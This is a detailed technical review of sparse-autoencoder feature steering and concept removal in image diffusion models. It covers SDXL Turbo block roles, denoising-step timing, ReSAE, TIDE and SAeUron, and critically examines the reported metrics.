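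Text edits can also change composition. In SDXL Turbo, adding the concept "Full shot" to the prompt "A dog" turned a close-up into a picture of the whole animal. But the method has no spatial mask, and strong edits sometimes changed unintended parts of the image. For example, adding "winter" to a picture of a tree and a bench also changed the style of the bench. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest letting users select regions as a future improvement.

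*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* comes closer to testing single features. Its SAE works on the second-to-last layer of the same model's text encoder. The researchers kept the roughly one-tenth of features that were active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in image captions. For each feature, they generated four images with and without steering and asked an image-reading language model to name the differences. Each label, such as "elderly" or "neon", therefore describes how steering the feature changes the image, unlike most labels in this field, which describe what activates a feature.

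They then tested the labels on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes. The steered images had a CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the label added, a small but statistically very clear difference. Measuring the effect of steering would also require the unedited images' similarity to the extended prompt, which the published comparison leaves out. Steering lowered similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, so it evidently displaced some of what the user asked for.

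Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to steer this way. It combines three text encoders, and many features the SAE learned from their joint output had no clear meaning.

### Why a changed instruction reveals little about the denoiser

The path from an edited prompt to the picture runs through every cross-attention layer. Let $C$ be the encoded prompt, with one row per token. Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values with its own learned matrices, so an edit $\Delta$ to the encoding changes them to

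$$K_\ell' = K_\ell + \Delta W^K_\ell, \qquad V_\ell' = V_\ell + \Delta W^V_\ell$$

One edit therefore enters the denoiser at many points, in a different form at each, and again at every denoising step. If a tiger appears, the direction $\Delta$ must have carried information that the denoiser used. But typing the word "tiger" would also have changed $C$ and produced a tiger, and neither experiment shows which layer turned the change in $C$ into a tiger's stripes.

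An edit inside the denoiser does not change $C$. When SDXL Turbo runs in one step, everything the network computes before the edited block is the same with and without the edit. Any difference between the images must therefore pass through that block's output, which makes it possible to compare blocks.

| Place of the edit | What changes | Confined to part of the image? | What a successful edit establishes |
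|---|---|---|---|
| Image embedding | One vector for the whole picture | No | The denoiser can turn this direction into visible content |
| Text encoder | The encoding of the prompt's tokens | No | The denoiser responds to this direction as it would to words |
| Denoiser block | The block's update at chosen positions and steps | Yes, though effects can spread | A change at this block is enough to alter the image |

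Features of the two embeddings still cause the image in the same sense as the prompt does. Kim and Ghadiyaram point out that many image models share a handful of text encoders, so one text-encoder SAE can work with several of them. This is convenient for users, but an SAE that works unchanged with different denoisers cannot describe what is particular to any of them.

The distinction between instruction and internal computation isn't perfectly clear. The cross-attention blocks of SDXL Turbo take the prompt as input, and some of their features, such as the one for the professor sloth in down.2.1, closely match a phrase in it. Such a feature may mostly pass the instruction on to later layers.

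### Removing SDXL Turbo's blocks one at a time

The deletions that Surkov and colleagues used to choose their four blocks also gave a first idea of what each block does. Deleting down.2.1 altered the whole composition, including the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Most colours and textures seemed to come from up.0.1. Deleting up.0.0 changed local details but left the composition largely the same. The effect of deleting mid.0 was hard to describe. Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks.

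From this and their experiments with individual features, the team proposed that down.2.1 first sets the overall composition, mid.0 then adds some kind of low-level meaning, up.0.0 fills in details that depend on both, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style.

The deletions alone are weak evidence for this, because the team judged them by eye on five prompts. Deleting down.2.1 also changes the input to the other three blocks, while deleting up.0.1 affects only later layers, so part of the large effect of down.2.1 may come from its position in the network.

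"Composition" also seems too narrow a name for down.2.1's role. Its features include 4998 for cartoons, 4074 for anime characters and 2301, which makes a picture look "evil". In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues say it changes style and adds objects. Judging by the published examples, down.2.1 influences what kind of picture it is, while up.0.1 influences surfaces, with features for tiger, giraffe and leopard patterns.

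### Texture and colour scores

Surkov and colleagues tested the proposed role of up.0.1 with two measurements. To measure texture, they activated one feature at a time on an empty prompt and computed the CLIP similarity between each resulting image and the word "texture".

For colour, they took ten images that strongly activate a feature and compared the colours in the regions where it was active. With $c_p$ as the colour of pixel $p$ and $w_p$ as the feature's activation there, the calculation is

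$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_p w_p\,c_p}{\sum_p w_p}, \qquad D = \frac{\sum_p w_p\,\lVert c_p - \bar c\rVert_1}{\sum_p w_p}$$

The first expression is the average colour, weighted by activation. The second is the average distance from that colour, where distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, with a maximum of 765. A low $D$ means the feature is active on regions of similar colour.

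| Images | Texture score | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 features | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 features | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 features | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 features | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 |
| Photographs of textures | 0.18 | not measured |

Both results fit the idea that up.0.1 handles colour and texture. Its colour distance is 19 per cent below that of random images, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the other blocks. But this comparison measures only where features are active, not what they produce.

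The texture score comes from interventions, but it is a crude measure. Images from up.0.1 score higher than photographs of real textures, so the score must also measure something other than texture. Images from up.0.0 score the same as the photographs, even though the team saw no connection between these images and the ones that activate the features. One likely reason is that the empty-prompt test adds the same vector at all 256 grid positions, which may well favour repeating patterns. However, all four blocks received the same treatment, so their ranking is more informative than their scores.

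### How far the effects spread

If up.0.0 and up.0.1 control local details, their features should mainly change the image where they are active. To test this, the team scaled features up and down on images that strongly activate them and measured the change in pixel colours, again with a maximum of 765. A pixel counted as inside the active area if the feature was more active there than at half of the image's grid positions, and outside if the activation there was zero.

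The published table's caption contradicts the accompanying text. The caption gives the order of each pair of numbers as outside the feature's active area, then inside it. In that order, every block would change the image more outside the active area, but according to the text, up.0.0 and up.0.1 have a stronger effect inside it.

The text's conclusion is almost certainly right, which means the caption gives the two numbers in the wrong order. The intervention adds nothing where the feature is inactive, so the area outside can change only through later layers. The team's painted edits also support this, since they left most of the surrounding picture intact. The table below therefore treats the first number in each pair as the change inside the area where the feature is active.

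| Block | $\beta=-10$ | $\beta=-5$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1, inside / outside | 148 / 116 | 124 / 94 | 101 / 79 | 129 / 106 |
| mid.0, inside / outside | 69 / 32 | 39 / 19 | 33 / 15 | 60 / 30 |
| up.0.0, inside / outside | 105 / 38 | 78 / 24 | 64 / 23 | 89 / 37 |
| up.0.1, inside / outside | 125 / 27 | 73 / 16 | 69 / 22 | 99 / 35 |

Features in up.0.1 changed the pixels 2.8 to 4.7 times as much inside the active area as outside it, and features in up.0.0 changed them 2.4 to 3.3 times as much. The ratio for down.2.1 was only about 1.3, so its features altered the picture nearly everywhere. This would be expected from a block that shapes the composition, but a strong disturbance in any early block might spread the same way.

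EPFL's project page describes activations in down.2.1 and up.0.1 as scattered and those in mid.0 and up.0.0 as more concentrated. The effects of up.0.1 are therefore local even though its features are not active only in compact spots. Features in down.2.1 affect the rest of the picture very differently, despite having similarly scattered activations.

### A strong block that the benchmark rarely selects

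In RIEBench, the benchmark that transfers features between paired images, Surkov and colleagues counted how many of the selected features came from each block.

| Type of edit | Block with the most selected features |
|---|---|
| Change, add or delete an object | up.0.0 |
| Change content or pose | up.0.0 |
| Change colour or material | up.0.1 |
| Change background or style | up.0.1 |

The results for colour, material and style fit the proposed roles. But down.2.1 contributed few features to any of the edits, which surprised the team because its features had strong effects in the app. Its small contribution to pose edits is especially hard to reconcile with the proposed roles, because deleting down.2.1 changed the orientation of objects, among other things.

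A likely explanation is that the benchmark selects features by activation rather than by measured effect. As a simplified example, suppose a down.2.1 feature differs by 2 between the two images and each unit of activation changes the picture by 5, while an up.0.0 feature differs by 8 and each unit changes the picture by 1. The benchmark would rank the up.0.0 feature higher, although transferring it would change the picture by 8 and transferring the down.2.1 feature would change it by 10. All decoder directions have length one, but blocks can still differ in their typical activations and in how sensitive later layers are to them.

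The image pairs probably matter too. The two images in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so features for the common layout would be about equally active in both and score close to zero. The team notes that the same pairing helps up.0.0, because its features work best when the surrounding picture already suits them.

The selection counts therefore show where the activations of two similar images differ most, and Surkov and colleagues go too far when they treat the most selected block as the most "impactful". The locality measurements are better evidence of how strong a block's effects are. They cover many features without favouring particular ones, and at a $\beta$ of 5, features in down.2.1 changed the active area about one and a half times as much as those in up.0.0 or up.0.1. Transferring the same number of features from each block separately would test more directly which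 block matters for which edit.

### Readable features with little effect

The reverse is true in mid.0, where most features are easy to interpret but editing them barely changes the image. These features are also only a small improvement on the block's neurons, whose specificity score is just 0.03 lower. The gap is 0.07 in up.0.0 and up.0.1 and 0.11 in down.2.1, so the SAE improves least on single neurons in the same block where its features affect the image least.

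The image evidently depends on mid.0's update about as much as on up.0.0's, at least on the part that the SAE misses. When the team replaced mid.0's updates with reconstructions from ten features, which lost 41 per cent of the variance, the images changed by an average LPIPS of 0.16. The same test on up.0.0 lost 36 per cent of the variance and changed the images by the same amount. Some of mid.0's influence may therefore lie in directions absent from the SAE's dictionary, or in combinations of many features that single edits do not reveal.

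Scaling a feature by its own activation may also understate how much its direction can affect the image. If mid.0 features typically have small activations, multiplying them by six still adds only a short vector. Adding vectors of equal length in every block would show whether a feature has little effect because its activations are small or because its direction has little influence on later layers.

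Other teams have changed images by intervening at the bottleneck, so mid.0's position there is not enough to explain its weak effects. In *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues report meaningful changes from editing a single SAE unit at a single denoising step. "H-space" refers to the activations at a U-Net's bottleneck. Tinaz and colleagues changed the style of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images through its middle block, though only partway through denoising. These experiments used different SAEs and intervention strengths, so they don't contradict the mid.0 result, but they make it unsafe to generalize that result to all bottlenecks.

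The proposal that different parts of the model control composition and texture applies only to SDXL's U-Net. The FLUX dictionary comes from a single layer, which Surkov and colleagues chose for its unusually large activations and its strong influence in preliminary tests. Xu and colleagues also steered at only one layer. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a diffusion transformer determines composition in some layers and texture in others.

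## At which denoising steps do features affect the image?

A model that takes 50 denoising steps runs each of its blocks 50 times, on a latent that begins as noise and ends as a nearly finished picture. A feature's effect can therefore depend on the step as well as the block, which experiments on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode cannot show. Tinaz and colleagues did the most detailed study of timing, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that features could move objects in the early steps and change the style in the middle steps, but altered little except fine texture near the end. The evidence is stronger for moving objects than for changing style.

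### Separate dictionaries for three moments

The team generated images from 200,000 prompts and recorded activations at the first, middle and last denoising steps. In their notation, time runs from $t = 1$ (pure noise) to $t = 0$ (the finished image). They then trained a separate SAE with 5,120 features for each combination of step, block and guidance pass. The three blocks are the U-Net's middle block and its nearest neighbours on the down-sampling and up-sampling paths. Because each step has its own SAEs, a feature's number at one step doesn't identify the same feature at another.

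The team did not want a language model to label the features, partly because such models can report objects that are not in the picture and are poor at spatial relations. They generated 40,000 more images and used vision models to name and outline the objects in each one. They then compared the positions where a feature was active, $A$, with the outline of each object, $B$, using the intersection over union (IoU):

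$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a feature is active at 10 positions, a church covers 8 and they share 7, the union has 11 positions and the IoU is 7/11, or 0.64. The team gave a feature an object's name when this score was above 0.5, so one feature can have several names, such as "grass", "lawn" and "golf course". To summarise the list, the team averaged the names' Word2Vec embeddings, vectors that are close together for related words. Since the labels name objects, they suit experiments on layout better than those on style.

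### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues predict where an object will appear by looking up the word vectors of the most active features at each grid position. They mark the positions where these vectors are close enough to the vector for the object's name. They tested this on 5,000 new prompts by comparing the marked areas with the objects' outlines in the finished images.

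At the first step, features in the middle block gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable. Two regions of equal size with this score share about 41 per cent of their area, so the features indicate roughly where an object will be but not its outline. The team does not compare the score with a simple guess, such as always marking the centre of the picture, which might also do fairly well because objects named in captions are often large and central.

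Predictions improved up to the middle of the process and then levelled off, perhaps partly because the reference outlines were imperfect. The team found that late predictions were often more accurate than the outlines. The up-sampling block gave the best predictions, and the middle block, with its coarser grid, gave the worst. Features also became more specific. At the middle step, the predicted area for a church covered the whole building, but at the last step it left out the doors and windows, probably because these had their own features.

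The prompt and the starting noise together determine the finished picture, and the middle block receives information about both during the first step, so it is not very surprising that this step already contains information about the layout. The noise could influence both the feature's activation and the object's position even if the feature does not affect the position.

### Moving a bee, a book or a dog

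To test for an effect, the team edited the middle block during one of three stages: early ($t = 1$ to 0.6, about 20 of the 50 steps), middle (0.6 to 0.2, about 20 steps) or final (0.2 to 0, about 10 steps). Each stage used the SAE trained at the nearest of the three moments. To move an object, the team strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere.

In the early stage, bees, books and dogs moved to the chosen quarter, while other content, such as a flower, stayed in the picture. In the middle stage, the objects stayed where they were and the picture became distorted. In one attempt to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed in place and a teacup there turned into a second book. The features could evidently still produce a book at this stage, but not move the existing one. In the final stage, only small details changed.

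The team then measured success with ten objects, including an apple, a car and a door. The segmentation model CLIPSeg scored how well each pixel matched the object's name, and the team checked whether the centre of mass of these scores fell in the chosen quarter.

| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quarter | Intervention strength $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 |
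| Final | 23% | 1,000 |
| Random baseline | 25% | none |

The baseline is sensible because the team tried to send every object to all four quarters, and an intervention that never moved anything would succeed one time in four. Early interventions did far better. The team considers the middle-stage result of 35 per cent comparable to the baseline, but does not say how many images it is based on. If there was one image for each of the 40 combinations of object and quarter, that would be 14 successes compared with 10 expected by chance, which is not a convincing difference.

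The early and middle stages are harder to compare because the early interventions used a strength ten times as high. A stronger intervention in the middle stage might have moved more objects, but it would more likely have spoiled the picture first, since a strength of 400 already distorted the pictures without moving the objects. The test also checks only the object's centre. A dog that fills most of the picture can pass if its centre is slightly above and to the left of the middle, so an 80 per cent success rate does not mean that 80 per cent of the objects were confined to one quarter of the picture.

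### Changing the style

To test style, the team chose three features from the middle-step dictionary: 1722 for a cartoon look, 524 for beach scenes with sea and sand, and 2137 for paintings. For the other two stages, they used the features whose word vectors were most similar to these. They added each feature at every position and tested it on 1,000 prompts. An intervention counted as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words in the feature's label by any amount.

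| Stage of the intervention | Success rate | Average gain in similarity | LPIPS distance from the unedited image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates. The order above follows the paper's table, where the averages agree with the results for the individual features.

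A change unrelated to style might raise the similarity about half the time, so 69 per cent is a weak result, and the early beach feature's 58 per cent is weaker still. Early interventions changed the picture a great deal, but mostly its composition. In an earlier workshop version, Tinaz and colleagues tried four other features at this stage, including one labelled "books" and one labelled "computer screen". Each feature gave different images similar lines and edges, but not a shared artistic style. Early features can therefore have consistent effects that a test for artistic style would not detect.

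The final stage did better than the team's summary suggests. Dividing the gain in similarity by the LPIPS distance gives 0.053 for the final stage, 0.055 for the middle stage and 0.011 for the early stage. Per unit of visible change, late interventions moved the image towards the intended style about as well as middle ones did. But they changed the image much less, and the final stage has only half as many steps. The team also tried a wide range of strengths for the cartoon feature and still saw only minor changes in texture, so increasing the strength does not seem to be enough to produce larger changes.

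Choosing features by word vectors adds some uncertainty. A label made of object names may contain little information about style, so the early beach and painting features could be poor matches. This is less of a concern for the cartoon feature, because the images that activated it had a cartoon look at all three moments. Its success rates were 77, 94 and 85 per cent, the same pattern as the averages.

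### Why good predictions do not mean control

By the end of denoising, the features predicted the layout best but could no longer change it. At a late step, the latent already contains a dog in a particular place, and the block computes its dog feature from that latent. The feature therefore carries information about where the dog is, but changing the feature does not erase the dog from the latent.

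A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two can come apart. Let 0 be the left edge of the picture and 1 the right edge, and suppose the latent currently places a dog at 0.2. An intervention makes the denoiser favour a position of 0.8. If an early stage keeps only 10 per cent of the latent's position and takes the rest from the denoiser, the dog ends up at

$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

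If a late stage keeps 99 per cent of the latent's position, the dog ends up at

$$0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.206$$

A feature that only encodes the dog's position in the current latent would predict its final position very well at the late stage, when almost nothing can change it, but poorly at the early stage, when the denoiser can still move the dog.

An accurate late activation map is therefore no evidence that the feature put the object there. A failed late intervention also does not show that the features had no part in placing the object 30 steps earlier. The early interventions show that these directions can set the layout when the intervention is very strong. Testing whether they normally do so would require removing the early features at their ordinary activations and checking whether the objects appeared elsewhere. Tinaz and colleagues did not try this.

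### Do features from a one-step model work over many steps?

Surkov and colleagues tested whether their one-step dictionaries also describe longer denoising processes. They applied the versions with 160 active features to 100 random images generated by SDXL Turbo in four steps and by the base SDXL model in 20 steps. They report that explained variance stayed high throughout both processes, even though none of the training data came from base SDXL.

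They also used cosine similarity to compare the feature activations at each pair of neighbouring steps. The similarity is 1 when the same features are active in the same proportions. The active features settled quickly and then overlapped strongly between neighbouring steps for most of the process.

Some overlap is expected anyway, because activations change slowly between steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* found that copying a block's activation from ten steps earlier explained 57 per cent of the variance. An SAE tends to encode similar activations with similar features. High overlap shows that a one-step dictionary still applies at later steps, but a feature that stays active may not have the same effect at each step.

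Surkov and colleagues tested the effects of adding features to SDXL during different parts of a 25-step denoising process. In one series, they started at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end. In another, they edited only five steps at a time. For example, they added the tiger-texture feature to a pirate's face and to a cat except for its ears.

Editing at every denoising step changed the images most, and starting later preserved more of the original. But later starts also meant shorter edits, with an edit from step 20 lasting only five steps, so these results alone can't show whether timing or length made the difference. Edits limited to five-step windows are a fairer comparison because they are all the same length. In these, features in up.0.1, the block for texture and colour, began to affect the image later than features in down.2.1, which influences the overall composition.

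Surkov and colleagues added the same direction in each window, which is an advantage over the three-stage experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In those experiments, Tinaz and colleagues changed both the stage and the dictionary, so their early and late features may differ in more than timing. But Surkov and colleagues judged their results by eye and give no success rates. Both teams found that composition responds earlier than texture, although they used different models and SAEs.

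Tinaz and colleagues intervened only in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given the result for up.0.1, a block further along the up-sampling path might have a stronger effect on texture or style in the last ten steps, so their experiments do not show that every feature has lost its influence by then.

The FLUX dictionary also worked on images made in more steps, at least in selected examples. It comes from one-step images by FLUX-schnell, the fast version of the model, but its features changed images that FLUX-schnell made in four steps and images that FLUX-dev, a slower version, made in 25 steps.

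### Giving each feature a time course

Training a separate dictionary for each step makes it hard to follow a feature over time, while a dictionary trained on one step may miss features that matter only at other steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* introduces ReSAE, which trains one SAE on the whole denoising process. The researchers recorded the update from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, spaced ten apart.

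One could simply join the six vectors into a single long vector and train an SAE on that. But much of what is present at one moment is still there at the next, so the SAE would spend many of its features on describing the same content again. ReSAE first removes what the previous moment predicts. For each grid position, the researchers fit a linear prediction of the activation $a_i$ from the one before it and keep only the remainder:

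$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $W_i$ is a fitted matrix and $b_i$ a fitted offset. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five remainders. As an invented example, take an activation with a single entry and suppose that half of its value carries over from each moment to the next. If something new with a value of 4 appears at the third moment, the two versions are

$$a = (0,\ 0,\ 4,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0.5), \qquad r = (0,\ 0,\ 4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

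New content appears in the remainders only at the moment it enters, so a feature can represent it with a decoder direction that is zero at the other five moments.

To use such a feature in the model, the researchers convert its decoder direction back into a series of activations. If $u_i$ is the part of the direction for moment $i$, the series is

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

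In the example, this turns $(0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0)$ back into $(0, 0, 4, 2, 1, 0.5)$. Each feature's time course then shows when the feature enters and how it carries over to later steps.

The researchers trained ReSAE with 3,840 features, of which about 50 are active for each grid position over the whole process. They compared it with an ordinary SAE of the same size trained on the six full activations. To measure timing, they calculated how much each feature's series changes at each of the five transitions beyond what the linear prediction explains. In 64 per cent of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the squared change occurred at a single transition, compared with 4 per cent of the ordinary SAE's features.

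That comparison favours ReSAE because it measures timing in the same terms used to train ReSAE. With plain differences between neighbouring moments, the shares were 59 per cent for ReSAE and 37 per cent for the ordinary SAE, so ReSAE's features are still more concentrated in time, but by a much smaller margin. ReSAE also reconstructs the original activations less well, explaining 47 per cent of their variance against 58 per cent for the ordinary SAE, though it does better on the remainders, with 31 against 18 per cent.

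Some features are easy to interpret. An early one is active for pictures with a woman as the main subject, a middle one for the fronts of houses with a lawn or driveway, and a late one for necklaces on display busts. But of eight selected late features, the necklace feature was the only one whose top images all showed the same kind of object, and six were mostly active along the image's border. Late features may therefore be harder to label, even when the step at which they enter is clear.

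### Switching the prompt during generation

To check whether the time courses are accurate, the researchers switched from one prompt to another during image generation, at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. They used 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger. They then compared the feature activations inside the edited object with those from a run without a switch, and trained a simple classifier to predict the switch step from the differences.

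The classifier was right 45 per cent of the time with ReSAE and 31 per cent with the ordinary SAE, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Earlier switches cause larger changes, so a classifier could succeed from the size of the difference alone. When the researchers rescaled all the differences to the same length, accuracy rose to 54 per cent for ReSAE and fell to 27 per cent for the ordinary SAE. ReSAE's result therefore depends on which features change, not just on how much they change in total.

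A second test needed no classifier. The researchers took the five features whose activations changed most and added up their time profiles, giving more weight to features that changed more:

$$E_i = \sum_k |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

$\Delta h_k$ is the change in the activation of feature $k$, and $\rho_{k,i}$ measures how strongly the feature acts at transition $i$. The estimated time of the switch is the first transition at which $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. With ReSAE, this estimate was correct in 60 per cent of cases. With the ordinary SAE, it was almost always the first transition and was correct in 25 per cent of cases. As a control, the researchers used the second prompt from the beginning, and the ReSAE estimate was correctly the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

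The switches also provide evidence about timing that doesn't depend on editing a feature. The researchers used LPIPS distance to measure how much each switch changed the edited object. The 90th percentile across pairs was 0.63 for a switch at step 9, 0.40 at step 19, 0.15 at step 29 and 0.04 at step 39. Even a completely new instruction had almost no visible effect in the last ten steps. Late interventions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore probably have weak effects more because of the stage of the process than because of a poor choice of features.

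ReSAE still correctly identified when late prompt switches occurred more often than chance, even though those switches barely affected the image. A new prompt can therefore change a feature's activation with little effect on the image. The test confirms that the features contain information about when the prompt changed. However, the researchers changed the prompt and only observed the features, so they acknowledge that the features' causal role remains open.

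### Does a time course improve steering?

The researchers repeated the classifier test with other ways of handling time, using similar numbers of active features. The last column shows how much of the variance in the original activations each design explains.

| Design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| One SAE on the joined activations | 31% | 33% | 58% |
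| A separate SAE for each moment, on the remainders | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| One SAE shared by all moments | 35% | 32% | 53% |

When the classifier could use all features, the separate SAEs were best for identifying when the switches happened. Their advantage is that each feature belongs to one moment in the denoising process, so a change in it shows when the switch happened. With only five features, ReSAE did about as well. ReSAE's main benefit is that researchers can follow a single feature through the whole process.

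For steering, the researchers moved each image towards the second prompt of its RIEBench pair and compared the designs at equal LPIPS distance, as described earlier. The table gives the gain in CLIP similarity to the second prompt.

| Method | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Separate SAEs on the remainders, 10 active features | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Separate SAEs on the activations, 10 active features | 0.190 | 0.387 |
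| SAE from the first moment, reused throughout | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| One SAE shared by all moments | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| Dense direction, no SAE | 0.139 | 0.319 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The 95 per cent interval for ReSAE's gain at a distance of 0.15, for instance, runs from 0.058 to 0.304. ReSAE clearly outperforms only the shared SAE, and only at a distance of 0.25. The reused SAE, which is applied much as Surkov and colleagues apply a one-step dictionary to many steps, shows no clear disadvantage here. The dense direction does about as well as the SAEs.

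The gains are probably on a scale of 0 to 100, because the similarity between an ordinary image and its caption is only about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. If so, all the methods changed similarity to the new prompt very little.

The steering test also cannot show when a feature matters, because each edit used the differences in all the features at once and continued through every denoising step. A more direct test would add a single late feature only around the step where it first appears, then add the same feature earlier and compare the images.

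### One dictionary that takes the step into account

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, took a different approach for PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. They trained one SAE per layer for all denoising steps, but first adjusted each activation $x$ according to the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

The scale and shift depend on the step and start from values that the transformer already uses for normalisation. They compensate for differences between activations from noisy latents and those from nearly clean ones. The same dictionary can then describe both, so a feature keeps its index and meaning at every step, but its decoder direction does not vary separately with the step.

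The adjustment helped slightly. Averaged over 28 layers, it lowered the squared reconstruction error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations from 0.935 to 0.944. Good reconstruction is easier for these SAEs because they are much less sparse than the others discussed here. They use 5 per cent of their features at a time, or about 3,700 of the 73,728 in the largest dictionary. Huang and colleagues also use the features for image editing and style transfer.

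The ReSAE researchers compared their method with a TIDE-style SAE on Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer, which takes class labels instead of prompts. They switched the label at one of three moments, so guessing would be right a third of the time. A classifier using five features identified the moment in 62 per cent of cases with ReSAE and 54 per cent with the TIDE-style SAE. The two were level once the researchers removed the information contained in the size of the change. With all features, ReSAE kept a clear lead, at 80 against 51 per cent before that correction.

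## Does removing a feature remove the concept from the image?

Most of the edits described so far add content or move it. Removing a feature tests whether the image depended on it. If someone removes a bear feature and the model still draws a bear, the model must have another way of drawing bears. The largest tests of this kind come from research on "unlearning", where researchers try to stop a trained model from producing a particular object, style or kind of harmful content. But they mainly want to remove the concept, so their edits are often much stronger than a test of dependence requires.

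### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) first looked for the right places to intervene in Stable Diffusion by replacing each cross-attention block in turn with a function that passes its input on unchanged. Removing block up.1.2 in this way made the style of the image almost entirely disappear. Removing up.1.1 degraded objects more than removing any other block did, but the objects remained visible.

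The team then trained one SAE for styles on up.1.2 and one for objects on up.1.1. Each has 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. Each SAE learned from the activations of all denoising steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for different points in the denoising process.

To find the features for a concept $c$, the team scores every feature $i$ at every step $t$. The score is the same difference in shares of activation as in RIEBench, but it compares a set of images $D_c$, made from prompts with the concept, to a set made from prompts without it. The team leaves out dead features and the most frequently active 1 per cent, then takes the highest-scoring features at each step, so the selection can change from step to step.

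During generation, the method changes a selected feature only where its activation is above its average for the whole validation set $D$:

$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i \quad \text{if } z_i > \mu(i,t,D)$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average activation at step $t$ over a set of images, and the multiplier $\gamma_c$ is a negative number that the team chooses for the concept. For example, suppose a bear feature has an average activation of 2 on bear images and 0.4 on all images. At a position where its activation is 3, a multiplier of −5 changes the activation to −5 × 2 × 3 = −30. At a position where its activation is 0.3, nothing changes. The method therefore uses the feature first to detect where the bear is and then to push the model away from it.

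### What the method removes and what it spares

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. Each test prompt asks for one object in one style, and image classifiers check whether the object and the style are recognisable. The removal score measures how often the classifier fails to recognise the target concept in images whose prompts ask for it. Two other scores measure how often the classifiers still recognise other concepts of the same kind and concepts of the other kind. If the target is a style, for example, one score covers the other styles and the other covers objects.

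The team compared SAeUron with nine other methods. ESD fine-tunes the generator, using classifier-free guidance to steer it away from the concept. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the concept. UCE recalculates the cross-attention weights, and SEOT removes the concept from the encoded prompt. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
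|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |

The SAeUron scores come from an early version of the paper, and a later version uses different settings. In the early version, SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods for removing styles and the second-best, after SalUn, for removing objects. Removing a style hardly affected anything else. Removing an object affected other content more, and the classifier then recognised the requested style only 77 per cent of the time.

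The removal score does not distinguish an image spoiled by the edit from one in which only the object has vanished. The classifier can also be unreliable. Prompts designed to bring a removed object back sharply lowered SAeUron's removal scores for objects, but the images' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attacks to 0.240 after successful ones. Cywiński and Deja explain that nothing replaces the removed object, so the classifier's predictions become largely random.

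The team also removed six styles one after another. The other methods increasingly damaged the remaining concepts, while SAeUron kept most of them intact.

For styles, the evidence comes from adding features as well as removing them. Strengthening a style's top-scoring features with an empty prompt produced images in that style, such as Picasso or pastel.

### Setting a feature to zero and pushing it below zero

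Setting a feature with activation $z$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{f}$ to zero subtracts its contribution, $z\mathbf{f}$. SAeUron's edit replaces $z$ with $-mz$, where $m = |\gamma_c|\,\mu(i,t,D_c)$, so the total change is

$$-mz\,\mathbf{f} - z\,\mathbf{f} = -(1+m)\,z\,\mathbf{f}$$

In the bear example, $m$ is 10, so the edit is eleven times as large as the one needed to remove the feature's contribution.

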